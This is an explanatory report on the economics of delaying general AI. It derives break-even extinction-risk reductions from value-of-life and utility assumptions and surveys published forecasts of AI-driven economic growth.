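# Break-even risk reductions: how much safer must the world become to justify delaying general AI?

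## The choice and the ideas needed to weigh it

A break-even risk reduction is the smallest fall in the probability of a catastrophe that would justify the losses from a precaution. Here the precaution is delaying general AI, meaning AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Many economists and AI researchers expect general AI to speed up economic growth, and some of them also think it could kill everyone. A society that takes both views seriously can consider giving up some growth for a while in return for some safety.

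One option is to let developers build and release general AI as soon as they can. The other is a narrow-only policy, under which the law holds back general AI for a set number of years but permits AI built for particular tasks, such as predicting protein shapes or forecasting the weather. People still get general AI when that period ends, and they keep whatever growth narrow AI brings in the meantime. "Catastrophe" means human extinction caused by AI, unless a passage names a milder outcome.

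The cost of delaying general AI is lost consumption, which economists can estimate, although their growth forecasts disagree. The benefit is harder to estimate because it is a lower chance of extinction, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much lower. Regulators often face the same problem, and their standard method for handling it is break-even analysis.

### Break-even analysis

In Circular A-4, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation. When an agency cannot quantify a benefit that may well be important, the 2003 version recommends "threshold" or "break-even" analysis. The agency works out how small the benefit's value could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. It can then judge whether the true value is likely to be higher.

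Suppose a rail safety rule costs $30 million a year and nobody knows how many deaths it will prevent. If the agency values each prevented death at $10 million, the rule breaks even if it prevents three deaths a year. Engineers who couldn't estimate the number themselves may still be able to judge whether three is plausible. Agencies have also used the method for counter-terrorism rules, where no one can count the attacks a rule prevents.

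The unknown in the circular's definition is the value of a benefit. An analyst weighing a delay to general AI uses the same algebra, but takes the value of survival as given and solves for a probability, the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay.

Agencies now work under the 2003 version of Circular A-4. OMB published a draft revision in April 2023 and made it final that November, as Febrizio, Hay and Xie describe in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. On 31 January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). Section 6(b) requires the budget director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the one of 17 September 2003. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, confirms the return to the 2003 text in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the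 Advances in Scholarship*. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, experts have pointed out that the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act requires peer review of such guidance, and nearly ten months after the order the administration had not called for any.

One difference between the two versions is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future costs and benefits. Cordes gives the 2003 default as 7% and the draft's proposal as 1.7%. A benefit of $100 forty years away counts as about $7 today at the higher rate and about $51 at the lower. The calculations on AI delay below use neither rate, so the change of circular does not affect them.

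### Points, percent and the value of a life

Break-even figures for risk are in percentage points, which are easy to confuse with percent. If the chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 9%, it falls by one percentage point, or 10 percent. If it falls from 2% to 1%, it also falls by one percentage point, but that is 50 percent. The two changes are equally valuable to a person whose life is at stake, since each removes one chance in a hundred of dying, but one may be much harder to achieve than the other.

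To compare such a change with lost income, economists use the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and is not the price of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The value of a statistical life in that group is therefore $10 million.

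US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, uses that figure in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual American GDP per head, which is about $85,000, but the $100,000 pays for decades of remaining life, so it need not come out of one year's income. If the danger arrives some time in the next ten or twenty years, people could spread the payment at 5% to 10% of income a year.

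Multiplying a risk by the value of a life becomes less reliable as the risk grows. Evidence on that value comes mostly from small risks, and the same arithmetic implies that avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million per person, which is more than most people have. A break-even figure of around one percentage point is therefore more reliable than one of twenty.

Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the US Environmental Protection Agency will stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits. This changes where one agency applies such values, but it isn't evidence that people care less about staying alive.

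Dollars are awkward for a calculation that spans decades of growth, so we can measure the value of life in years of consumption instead. Jones divides a $10 million value of a statistical life by average American consumption, about $56,000 in 2023, and finds that the remaining life of a 40-year-old is worth around 180 years of consumption. Over 40 remaining years, that is 4.5 years of consumption per life-year. The calculations here use 6 years of consumption per life-year, or 240 for the 40 years. At Jones's consumption figure, that implies a value of a statistical life of about $13.4 million.

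With that number, a reader can work out how much a policy must reduce risk to break even. Suppose a policy costs each person two years' consumption, for instance by making everyone 5% poorer for forty years. Remaining life is worth 240 years' consumption, so removing one percentage point of risk is worth 2.4 years' consumption, and the break-even risk reduction is 2 divided by 240, or about 0.8 points. With Jones's figure of 180 instead of 240, it would be 1.1 points. In simulations, Jones varies the value of life from 90 to 270 years' consumption, which is half to one and a half times the central figure. Across that range, the policy's break-even risk reduction falls from 2.2 points to 0.7.

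### Whether the policy would work

The policy would have to reduce risk by 0.8 points to break even. That figure would be the same whether the policy actually removed five points of risk or none.

Dividing the break-even reduction by the total risk gives the share of the risk that the policy must remove, which is often more informative than the reduction alone. With a break-even reduction of 0.8 points and a 10% chance of catastrophe without the policy, the policy must remove more than about a twelfth of the risk to be worthwhile. If the chance is 2%, it must remove more than two-fifths. If the chance is 0.5%, no policy that needs this reduction can be worthwhile, however well it works, because the total risk is less than 0.8 points.

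Beyond that check, someone has to make a separate judgement about effectiveness. Jones states this judgement explicitly. The paper assumes that AI will arrive anyway and calculates the best amount to spend on making it safer. That differs from deciding whether to delay AI, but effectiveness matters in the same way. In the central case, the risk of extinction is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. If a year's GDP would instead remove less than about 15% of the removable part, and everything else stayed the same, including the value of the lives at risk, a calculation from Jones's equation puts the best amount to spend at zero.

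In a Stanford business school article about the work, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have reduced it. A narrow-only policy could fail for the same two reasons.

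### Utility and curvature

The calculation above measured the policy's cost in years of consumption, which is good enough for small losses. But general AI might make people several times richer, and then it matters how much good the extra money does them. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns a number to how well off a person is at each level of consumption. Nearly all the functions in use are curved so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

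The usual family of utility functions has one parameter, γ (gamma), that sets the amount of curvature. The utility of consumption *c* is a constant plus *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or plus the natural logarithm of *c* when γ is 1. The constant doesn't affect choices between more and less money, but it matters a great deal in choices between money and survival because it sets how good it is to be alive at today's income.

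With gamma at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $40,000 to $80,000. With gamma at 2, the second of these doublings adds half as much as the first. The table shows how much a year of higher consumption adds to a person's welfare, measured in years of present consumption.

| Consumption in that year | No curvature (γ = 0) | Logarithmic (γ = 1) | γ = 2 |
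|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 times today's | 9 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 100 times today's | 99 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

When gamma is 2, the value Jones chooses, greater wealth can raise the value of a year of life by at most one year's consumption at today's level. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, but it rises slowly. Even a hundredfold increase in consumption adds only 4.6 times today's annual consumption, less than the 6 times assigned to being alive that year. The curvature of utility therefore has a large effect on how much risk a person should accept for faster growth, a question that Jones's earlier model of growth and extinction directly addresses.

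No one can be very sure of the right value of gamma. Cordes agrees with several commenters on the 2023 draft circular that the idea that extra income is worth less as income rises rests more on what seems reasonable than on evidence, and that it need not hold between one person and another. The second objection does not apply to a calculation about a single average person, but the first does, and it is a good reason to try more than one value.

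### Why a delay goes on costing after it ends

Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to a total that includes the earlier increases. Compounding matters more at higher growth rates. An economy that grows 2% a year is 22% larger after ten years, only slightly more than the 20% you would get by adding up the yearly rates. At 10% a year, it is 159% larger rather than 100%. Compounding also matters more over longer periods. After forty years, an economy growing at 3% a year has more than tripled, while one growing at 2% has slightly more than doubled, so the extra percentage point has made people nearly 50% richer.

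The important consequence of a delay comes after it ends. Suppose general AI would raise yearly growth from 2% to 3%, a growth boost of one percentage point, and a ten-year narrow-only policy gives up half of that boost (the share forgone). A society with the policy grows at 2.5% for the decade, while one without it grows at 3% and ends up about 5% richer. If both then grow at 3%, the 5% gap will still be there in year forty. It closes only if the society that waited grows faster than 3% for a time, which is called catch-up. Without catch-up, most of the loss from a ten-year delay comes after the ten years are over.

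### The reference case

The calculations below start from one set of assumptions and change one input at a time. They are original to this report, and the totals do not come from a published study.

| Input | Reference case |
|---|---|
| Remaining life | 40 years |
| Value of a life-year | 6 years of average consumption |
| Growth without AI | 2% a year |
| Length of the delay | 10 years |
| Share of the growth boost forgone | one half |
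| Catch-up after the delay | none |
| Discounting | none |
| Curvature | 1 (logarithmic utility) |

Some of these values are standard official choices. According to Cordes, the British government builds its discount rate of 3.5% from long-run growth of 2%, a curvature of 1 and a further 1.5% for people's preference for having things sooner. The reference case uses the same growth and curvature but omits the 1.5%, so a person's welfare counts equally however far in the future it occurs. A dollar lost later still counts for less than a dollar lost now, because people will be richer by then and will miss it less. Other values are closer to guesses. Nobody has measured the share forgone, and assuming no catch-up gives the delay the full cost of a permanent gap.

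The calculations all hold fixed the discount rate, other dangers during a delay, how much risk a narrow-only policy would actually remove, how gains and losses are distributed among people, and how rival countries and companies behave.

The growth boost is missing from the table. Forecasts of it vary too much for a single figure to represent them, and the break-even risk reduction depends on it more directly than on anything else in the list.

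## The basic calculation, step by step

Two possible boosts to yearly growth illustrate the calculation, one from 2% to 3% and the other from 2% to 10%. Growth forecasters are better placed to judge which is more realistic. All other inputs come from the reference case, and figures without a named source are original calculations.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if developers go ahead at once. Let U_G be the welfare an average person gets over their remaining life if general AI arrives now and humanity survives. Let U_N be the same total under the narrow-only policy, again assuming survival. Death counts as zero welfare.

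Going ahead gives people U_G with probability 1 − p, so their expected welfare is (1 − p) × U_G. If the policy lowers the probability of catastrophe by an amount r, they survive with probability 1 − p + r, and their expected welfare is (1 − p + r) × U_N. The policy breaks even when the two are equal:

(1 − p + r) × U_N = (1 − p) × U_G

Dividing both sides by U_N and then subtracting (1 − p) leaves r on its own:

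**break-even risk reduction = (1 − p) × (U_G / U_N − 1)**

The second bracket is the proportion by which lifetime welfare is higher without the delay. If going ahead makes a surviving person's remaining life 2% better, the policy has to remove a little under two percentage points of risk. The figure is below two because the first bracket accounts for the fact that only people who survive benefit from extra growth. The more dangerous general AI is, the less welfare a delay sacrifices. The first bracket lowers the answer by a tenth when p is 10% and by half when p is 50%.

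No policy can remove more risk than there is, so r cannot be larger than p. Putting that limit into the formula and rearranging gives a condition on p:

**p must be at least 1 − U_N / U_G**

The right-hand side is the cutoff risk. If the probability of catastrophe is below this cutoff, the delay isn't justified even if it makes general AI perfectly safe.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gets the same expression from an all-or-nothing choice, in which a planner either adopts a growth-boosting AI permanently, accepting a one-time chance that it kills everyone, or never adopts it. The highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of welfare without the AI to welfare with it. The break-even formula extends this rule to an alternative that removes only part of the danger. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same condition to ask how much extinction risk a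 benevolent planner would tolerate.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this calculation to length of life alone. If people have 40 years left without superintelligence and could expect 1,400 with it, launching gives them a longer expected life than never launching as long as the risk is below about 97%. Jones's cutoffs are mostly far lower. The algebra is the same, so the difference must come from what each author counts as welfare.

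### Putting growth into the formula

With logarithmic utility, the welfare from one year of life is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. The 6 is the value of a year of life at today's consumption, and ln(c) is the value that extra consumption adds.

Jones arrived at 6 by spreading a $10 million value of a statistical life over 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year, and dividing by consumption of about $40,000 per person. Using Jones's later consumption figure, for 2023, lowers the answer to 4.5, as shown earlier, but official values of life have also risen. The US Department of Transportation (2021), in guidance it has since updated, puts the value of a statistical life at $13.2 million for 2023. Spread over 40 years, that is 5.9 years of consumption per life-year, so 6 is still reasonable.

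The 40-year figure also has some support outside the United States. Bostrom subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a global life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, and rounds the result to 40.

Without the constant 6, a year of life at today's consumption would be worth exactly as much as being dead, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Some models set the constant less visibly, through the units of consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and give death a utility of zero. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. With logarithmic utility, that makes a life-year worth ln(47,000), or nearly 11 years of consumption. This is almost twice the value Jones uses, which matters when comparing their logarithmic results with his.

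Logarithms also make growth easy to handle. If consumption grows at a steady rate g, its logarithm rises by g every year, so a year of life t years from now is worth 6 + g × t. Adding this up over H remaining years gives 6H + gH²/2. (This treats growth as compounding continuously. Compounding once a year instead would lower the results slightly.)

The loss from the delay comes in two parts. During the delay, which lasts T years, the logarithm of consumption falls behind by the share forgone times the growth boost each year. The gap starts at zero and ends at share forgone × growth boost × T. Its average over the delay is half of that, so the loss in those years is share forgone × growth boost × T²/2. After the delay the gap stays the same, because there is no catch-up, and people live with it for the remaining H − T years. The two parts add up to:

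**loss = share forgone × growth boost × T × (H − T/2)**

The result is in years of present consumption. The growth rate without AI has dropped out, since it is the same on both paths.

Dividing the loss by 6H, the value of the remaining life at today's consumption, gives a quick version of the break-even reduction:

**share forgone × growth boost × T × (H − T/2) ÷ 6H**

The quick test leaves out the factor (1 − p) and the increase in the value of survival as people get richer. Both omissions raise the required risk reduction, so a policy that passes the quick test also passes the full one, as long as the economy is growing.

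The earlier example of a policy that makes everyone 5% poorer used an even rougher rule, that a policy has to remove about a sixth of a percentage point of risk for each 1% of consumption lost for life. Jones's simplest model works on the same principle. Running the AI for another year permanently raises consumption by 10% but carries some chance of ending the world. At today's value of life, this is worthwhile if the chance is below 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. Jones therefore finds that the planner should switch the AI on if the risk is 1% a year and leave it off if the risk is 2%.

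### The reference case in numbers

If general AI raises growth by one point, the economy grows at 3%, and the extra consumption over 40 years is worth 0.03 × 40² ÷ 2, or 24 years of present consumption. Being alive for those 40 years is worth 6 × 40, or 240, so U_G is 264.

Under the narrow-only policy, the income gap reaches about 5% by the end of the delay, as in the earlier example. People lose 0.25 years of consumption during the delay and 1.5 years (0.05 × 30) afterwards. The total loss is 1.75 years, six-sevenths of it after the delay, and U_N is 262.25.

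Dividing 264 by 262.25 and subtracting 1 gives 0.0067, or about 0.67 percentage points. This is then multiplied by (1 − p), where p is the chance of catastrophe without the policy. If p is 10%, the result is 0.60 points, so a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 10% to 9.4%.

With a growth boost of eight points, the same steps give a loss of 14 years and a break-even reduction of about 4.6 points.

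| | Growth boost of 1 point | Growth boost of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with general AI | 3% | 10% |
| Growth during the delay | 2.5% | 6% |
| U_G, years of consumption | 264 | 320 |
| Loss from the delay | 1.75 | 14 |
| U_N | 262.25 | 306 |
| Break-even reduction before the factor (1 − p) | 0.67 points | 4.6 points |
| The same when p is 10% | 0.60 points | 4.1 points |
| Quick version | 0.73 points | 5.8 points |
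| Cutoff risk | 0.66% | 4.4% |

The loss is eight times as large in the second column, but the break-even reduction is only about seven times as large, because survival is worth more in a richer world. For the same reason, the quick version's answer is 9% too high for the small boost and 28% too high for the large one, which is too inaccurate for anything beyond a first look. Compounding once a year would make less difference, lowering the break-even reductions from 0.67 to 0.65 points and from 4.6 to 4.3 points.

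The cutoff risk is easiest to see in the eight-point case. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the policy has to remove 4.3 percentage points, which is possible in principle but requires eliminating nearly all the danger. If the chance is 4%, the policy has to remove 4.4 points, which is impossible because the total risk is only 4 points.

These cutoffs are for a ten-year delay, and the cutoffs for giving up general AI altogether are much higher. In a world that never builds it, growth stays at 2% and lifetime welfare is 256. Compared with that, an eight-point boost to growth is worth a risk of up to 20%. Jones's figure for nearly the same boost and utility function is 35%. It is higher mainly because faster growth is worth more when later years are included, and Jones's model includes all future years, at an effective discount rate of 2%, while the reference case stops after 40.

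General AI can be worth the risk compared with never having it and still be worth delaying. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% and the boost is eight points should prefer going ahead to never having general AI, since 10% is below the 20% cutoff. But they should prefer a ten-year delay to going ahead now if the delay removes at least 4.1 of the ten percentage points of risk.

One simplification in the formula makes delay look worse than it should. The formula assigns zero welfare to anyone who dies in a catastrophe, as if the catastrophe always happened today. But if general AI arrives ten years later, so does the danger, and even the people it eventually kills will have lived those ten years. Timing can matter a lot. In Growiec and Prettner's model, with logarithmic utility, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner would be indifferent between never having the technology and certain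 extinction 42 years after an AI takeover.

The formula leaves out the extra years people would live if the delay postponed a catastrophe, so its break-even figures are too high for anyone who values those years. Suppose the risk is 10%, and a catastrophe would come immediately without the policy and in year ten with it. Counting the extra years lowers the break-even reduction in the eight-point case from 4.1 points to 2.6. In the one-point case, the delay is worthwhile even if it removes no risk, because postponing a one-in-ten chance of death by a decade is worth more than the lost growth.

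### Counting catastrophe only as lost income

The most common error in calculations like this is to treat extinction as only a fall in income to zero. This is an easy mistake because growth forecasts are about income, and a modeler who already has a spreadsheet column for consumption can represent extinction by filling it with zeros.

Economists used to value lives in a similar way. The human capital method, which values a life at roughly what the person would have gone on to earn, was dominant through the early 1970s, according to Robinson's *Philosophical Origins of the Economic Valuation of Life*. Studies of what people will pay for safety give larger figures, usually 3 to 10 times average lifetime income or consumption, according to Martin and Pindyck's *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020).

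Martin and Pindyck also point out that most of the economic literature on catastrophes models them as drops in consumption, which cause a marginal loss of utility, rather than as deaths, which cause a total loss. By their account, the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed about 4 to 5% of the populations of Europe and the United States but had a minimal effect on GDP and on the consumption of survivors. A model that tracks only consumption per person would show almost no loss from it.

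In the break-even formula, the error amounts to using linear utility (utility with no curvature) and giving no separate value to being alive. Jones notes that a life-year is then worth exactly one year of consumption. For the eight-point boost, lifetime welfare becomes total consumption over 40 years, which is 536 times today's annual consumption with general AI now and 361 times with the delay. The ratio is 1.48, so the break-even reduction is about 48 points instead of 4.6. For the one-point boost, it is 4.7 points instead of 0.67.

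This error can reverse a decision, because it raises the cutoff risk for the eight-point boost from 4.4% to 33%. With the wrong cutoff, a government that believed the chance of extinction was 10% would reject a ten-year delay even if the delay were certain to remove the whole risk. With the correct one, removing two-fifths of the risk would be nearly enough to justify the delay.

There are two separate mistakes, and correcting only one still leaves the answer far too high. The table shows the break-even reduction for the eight-point boost under each combination of corrections, before multiplying by (1 − p).

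| | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| A life-year is worth 1 year of consumption | 48 points | 13 points |
| A life-year is worth 6 years of consumption | 31 points | 4.6 points |

The curvature of the utility function makes the larger difference. After 40 years, consumption is about 55 times today's level without the delay and 37 times with it. Under linear utility, the loss in that one year equals 18 years of present consumption, three times the value of being alive for a year now. Under logarithmic utility, it equals 0.4 years of present consumption. Most people would probably agree that having 37 times today's average consumption for a year, instead of 55 times, is not nearly as bad as losing three years of life at today's living standard.

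### Yearly risks, percentages and misplaced decimals

Several smaller errors come from mixing units. The break-even reduction refers to a one-off probability, the total chance that general AI causes a catastrophe. Many models use a yearly risk instead, and a risk that sounds small for one year can become large over several decades. In one of Jones's examples the planner runs the AI for 40 years at a risk of 1% a year. The chance of surviving all 40 is about 67%, so the one-off risk is 33%. (Simply adding the yearly figures would give 40%, which is too high because nobody can die twice.)

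Reductions in yearly risk must also be converted to reductions in total risk before they are compared with the break-even figure. Houlden (2024), in a follow-up to Jones's paper that is also called *The AI Dilemma*, considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. If the AI then runs for 40 years, the larger cut lowers the total risk from 33.0% to 30.2%. This one-off reduction of 2.7 percentage points is about four times a break-even figure of 0.67 points, even though the yearly cut is only 0.1 points.

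Confusing percent with percentage points can mislead in the other direction. If an advocate says that a delay will cut a 10% risk by 10%, and the break-even reduction is 4.1 percentage points, the delay falls short because it removes only one point. Comparing 10 with 4.1 would wrongly suggest that the delay is easily justified. The safest habit is to write down the probability of catastrophe with and without the policy, over the same period, and subtract one from the other.

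Growiec and Prettner write that, for an economy growing at 30%, with a discount rate of 3% and a curvature of 1.5, their planner would accept at most about a 0.0028% risk of immediate misalignment. Their results table gives 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28%. Solving their equation again confirms the table, so the percentage in their text is too low by a factor of a hundred.

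## Choosing the growth forecast

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth range from less than 0.1 to almost 30 percentage points. The loss from a delay is proportional to this number, so anyone who picks a forecast from either end of the range has largely decided the answer before looking at the evidence on risk.

Much of the gap is because the forecasters are answering different questions. Most of the low numbers come from economists who estimate how much firms will save over five or ten years by using AI tools much like today's. The high numbers come from people who ask how an economy would behave once machines can do nearly all its work, including research. A narrow-only policy holds back general AI, so how much growth it gives up depends on the answer to the second question, for which there is less evidence.

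### Multiplying tasks by savings

The modest forecasts start from accounting. Suppose a group of tasks makes up 4% of all costs in an economy, and AI makes those tasks a quarter cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 1% fewer resources. The general version of this result is called Hulten's theorem. To use it, a forecaster needs the share of the economy's work that AI affects and the average saving on that work.

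Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the theorem to AI in 2024. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists his inputs, along with those of thirteen other forecasts. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could take on or speed up about 20% of the tasks in the US economy. Firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each, and 4.6% × 27% is about 1.2%. The gain for the whole economy is smaller because labour is only part of what a task costs (about 57%, his figures imply). Acemoglu put that gain at no more than 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

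The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, lowers the ceiling to 0.66%. Acemoglu thinks even this could be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, and some later gains will have to come from harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so errors in them multiply too. Doubling all three would raise Acemoglu's result eightfold, to nearly 0.6 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but read the evidence on each input differently, and got a median of 0.68 points, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The inputs also go out of date quickly. Several of these forecasters, including Acemoglu, take the share of tasks from research on what language models could do in 2023, and newer models can do far more.

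Still, this method can forecast only limited growth, even with better inputs. If AI took on every task in the economy and saved 27% of the labour cost on each, productivity would rise about 15% in ten years, or 1.5 points a year. The method counts each saving once and leaves out any further savings that cheaper research might lead to later.

The other modest forecasts use variations of the same method. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) builds on Acemoglu's framework but counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. About 42% of jobs meet that threshold, according to Cunningham. The paper keeps the 23% figure for profitable automation, so AI affects roughly a tenth of GDP, and assumes that the labour saving rises from 25% to 40% over several decades. It concludes that AI will make GDP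 1.5% larger by 2035, or 0.15 percentage points a year, and 3.7% larger by 2075. The yearly contribution peaks at 0.2 points in 2032 and then fades.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expect a gain from AI of about 1% in Europe over five years, or 0.2 points a year. They estimate that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could reduce this gain by more than 30% if those rules halved AI's reach in the work they cover. A European Central Bank (ECB) forecast for the euro area comes to about 0.3 points a year over ten years.

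The OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, gets higher figures than Acemoglu, even though it assumes a similar saving per task, 30%. Its economists add the gains that spread when one industry's products become cheaper inputs for another, then subtract some growth because industries that AI barely improves come to make up more of the economy. In 2024 they forecast that AI would add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the United States. Their 2025 update covers the whole G7 and gives 0.4 to 1.3 points for the countries most exposed to AI, such as the United States and Britain. The OECD's top figure assumes that AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and that its capabilities expand, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026). With slow adoption, the gain is 0.2 to 0.4 points.

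In March 2023, Goldman Sachs published one of the highest forecasts, about 1.5 points a year for ten years. Its analysts assumed that generative AI could replace up to a quarter of current work. The ten years start only once adoption is widespread, and with earlier technologies the boom began about twenty years after the breakthrough. The Bank for International Settlements also uses 1.5 points, but it took the number partly from Goldman Sachs, so the two should not count as independent estimates. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas give a more cautious figure. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes their chart of American income to 2050, in which the middle path adds about 0.3 points a year, another rises towards unlimited abundance, and a third, labelled "extinction", falls to zero.

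Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek add a second effect to the recipe. They suppose that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive. Those workers account for about 60% of the economy, so output rises 18% over ten years. But some of them are researchers and engineers, and if they invent things faster, productivity keeps growing faster. To account for this, the economists add one percentage point to annual productivity growth indefinitely. The explosive forecasts assume that this second effect is much larger.

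### When output feeds back into itself

Rich economies grow slowly partly because they can use income to build more machines but not to produce more workers, and extra machines soon add little output without more people to run them. If AI can do a worker's job, this limit goes away. Companies can reinvest their income in computers that do the work of additional people, then use what those computers earn to buy more.

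Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as an increase in world output of more than 30% in a year. They calculate that a digital worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that price, the economy would grow more than 30% a year if it saved at least a fifth of its income, even with no technological progress. Some Western countries have saved that much, and East Asian countries have saved more.

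That result depends heavily on the $15,000 figure, which is based on the assumption that AI software will be as efficient as the brain. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that machines wear out at much less than 30% a year. That rate may be too low for computer chips, which become outdated quickly.

Research makes the feedback stronger, even though new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Estimates for the US economy suggest that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. Suppose doubling the stock of machines, including digital workers, raises output by 60% with technology unchanged. If society also doubles its research effort, output rises by another 25%, which doubles it in total (1.6 × 1.25 = 2). If doubling the machines raises output by more than 60%, total output more than doubles, and growth speeds up with each doubling of machines and research.

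Erdil and Besiroglu think this is about as likely as not to happen by the end of the century. They mention a 2021 report in which Tom Davidson gives explosive growth a 30% chance this century, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Both estimates are judgements about whether such models apply outside the conditions in which economists have tested them, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence in their own.

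The research group Epoch AI built the most detailed simulation of the process. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a model in which investment buys computing power, computing power determines which tasks AI can do, and automation raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate 50 to 70% of tasks. They then added three frictions: investors are unsure how far automation can go, developers capture only part of the value of their research, and people who lose work to AI never move to other tasks. With these frictions, growth was still 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks.

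Some of the model's output is plainly wrong. With its default settings, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The model puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about fifty times the largest commitment they compare it with, and they can't fully explain the difference. Growth in the model depends on that investment, so the model is poor evidence about the timing of growth. It also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which makes growth too low, and lets software replace people in every task without needing robots, which makes growth too high. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a plainer introduction, explains both assumptions.

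Economists have since looked more closely at automating research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops. In one, progress in one research field helps other fields, and in the other, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

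That result is striking given so little automation outside software, and other economists give reasons for caution. Trammell and Korinek review the theory and find that automating all production would by itself sharply raise growth, while automating research alone might not. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, points out that research has its own bottlenecks. How much AI speeds up a field depends on how many of its tasks AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

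Growiec and Prettner derive their forecast more simply. They argue that once machines can do every essential task, output can grow about as fast as the stock of computers and robots. Computing power has historically grown 20 to 30% a year, so they expect output growth in that range, assuming that shortages of energy and other hardware don't limit it.

### The tasks that remain

Economists have good reason to doubt all this, because something similar should already have happened. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats a comparison by Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose work on AI risk appears above. The computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years.

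*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) summarises an explanation that Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones offered in 2019. Production needs many different tasks, and plenty of one is a poor substitute for another. When machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and those tasks limit total output. If firms automate the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the economy settles into steady growth. The growth rate depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2%. Growth stays at 2% as long as that pace holds, and would rise to 4% if AI doubled it.

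Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a formula for the most extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and everything else stays the same. If those tasks make up a share *s* of the economy's costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output is multiplied by

**(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))**

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Making all cognitive work free and unlimited would raise GDP by about 19%, which their draft rounds to 18%. They take cognitive work to be a third of the economy. Spread over twenty years, the 19% gain is less than one percentage point of growth a year.

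The answer depends heavily on σ. The GATE model's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, at which the same formula gives a gain of 87%. At 0.75, output more than triples. Much of the dispute between the two camps is therefore about how well abundant AI work can make up for scarce human work, which can't be settled with past data because the technology doesn't exist yet.

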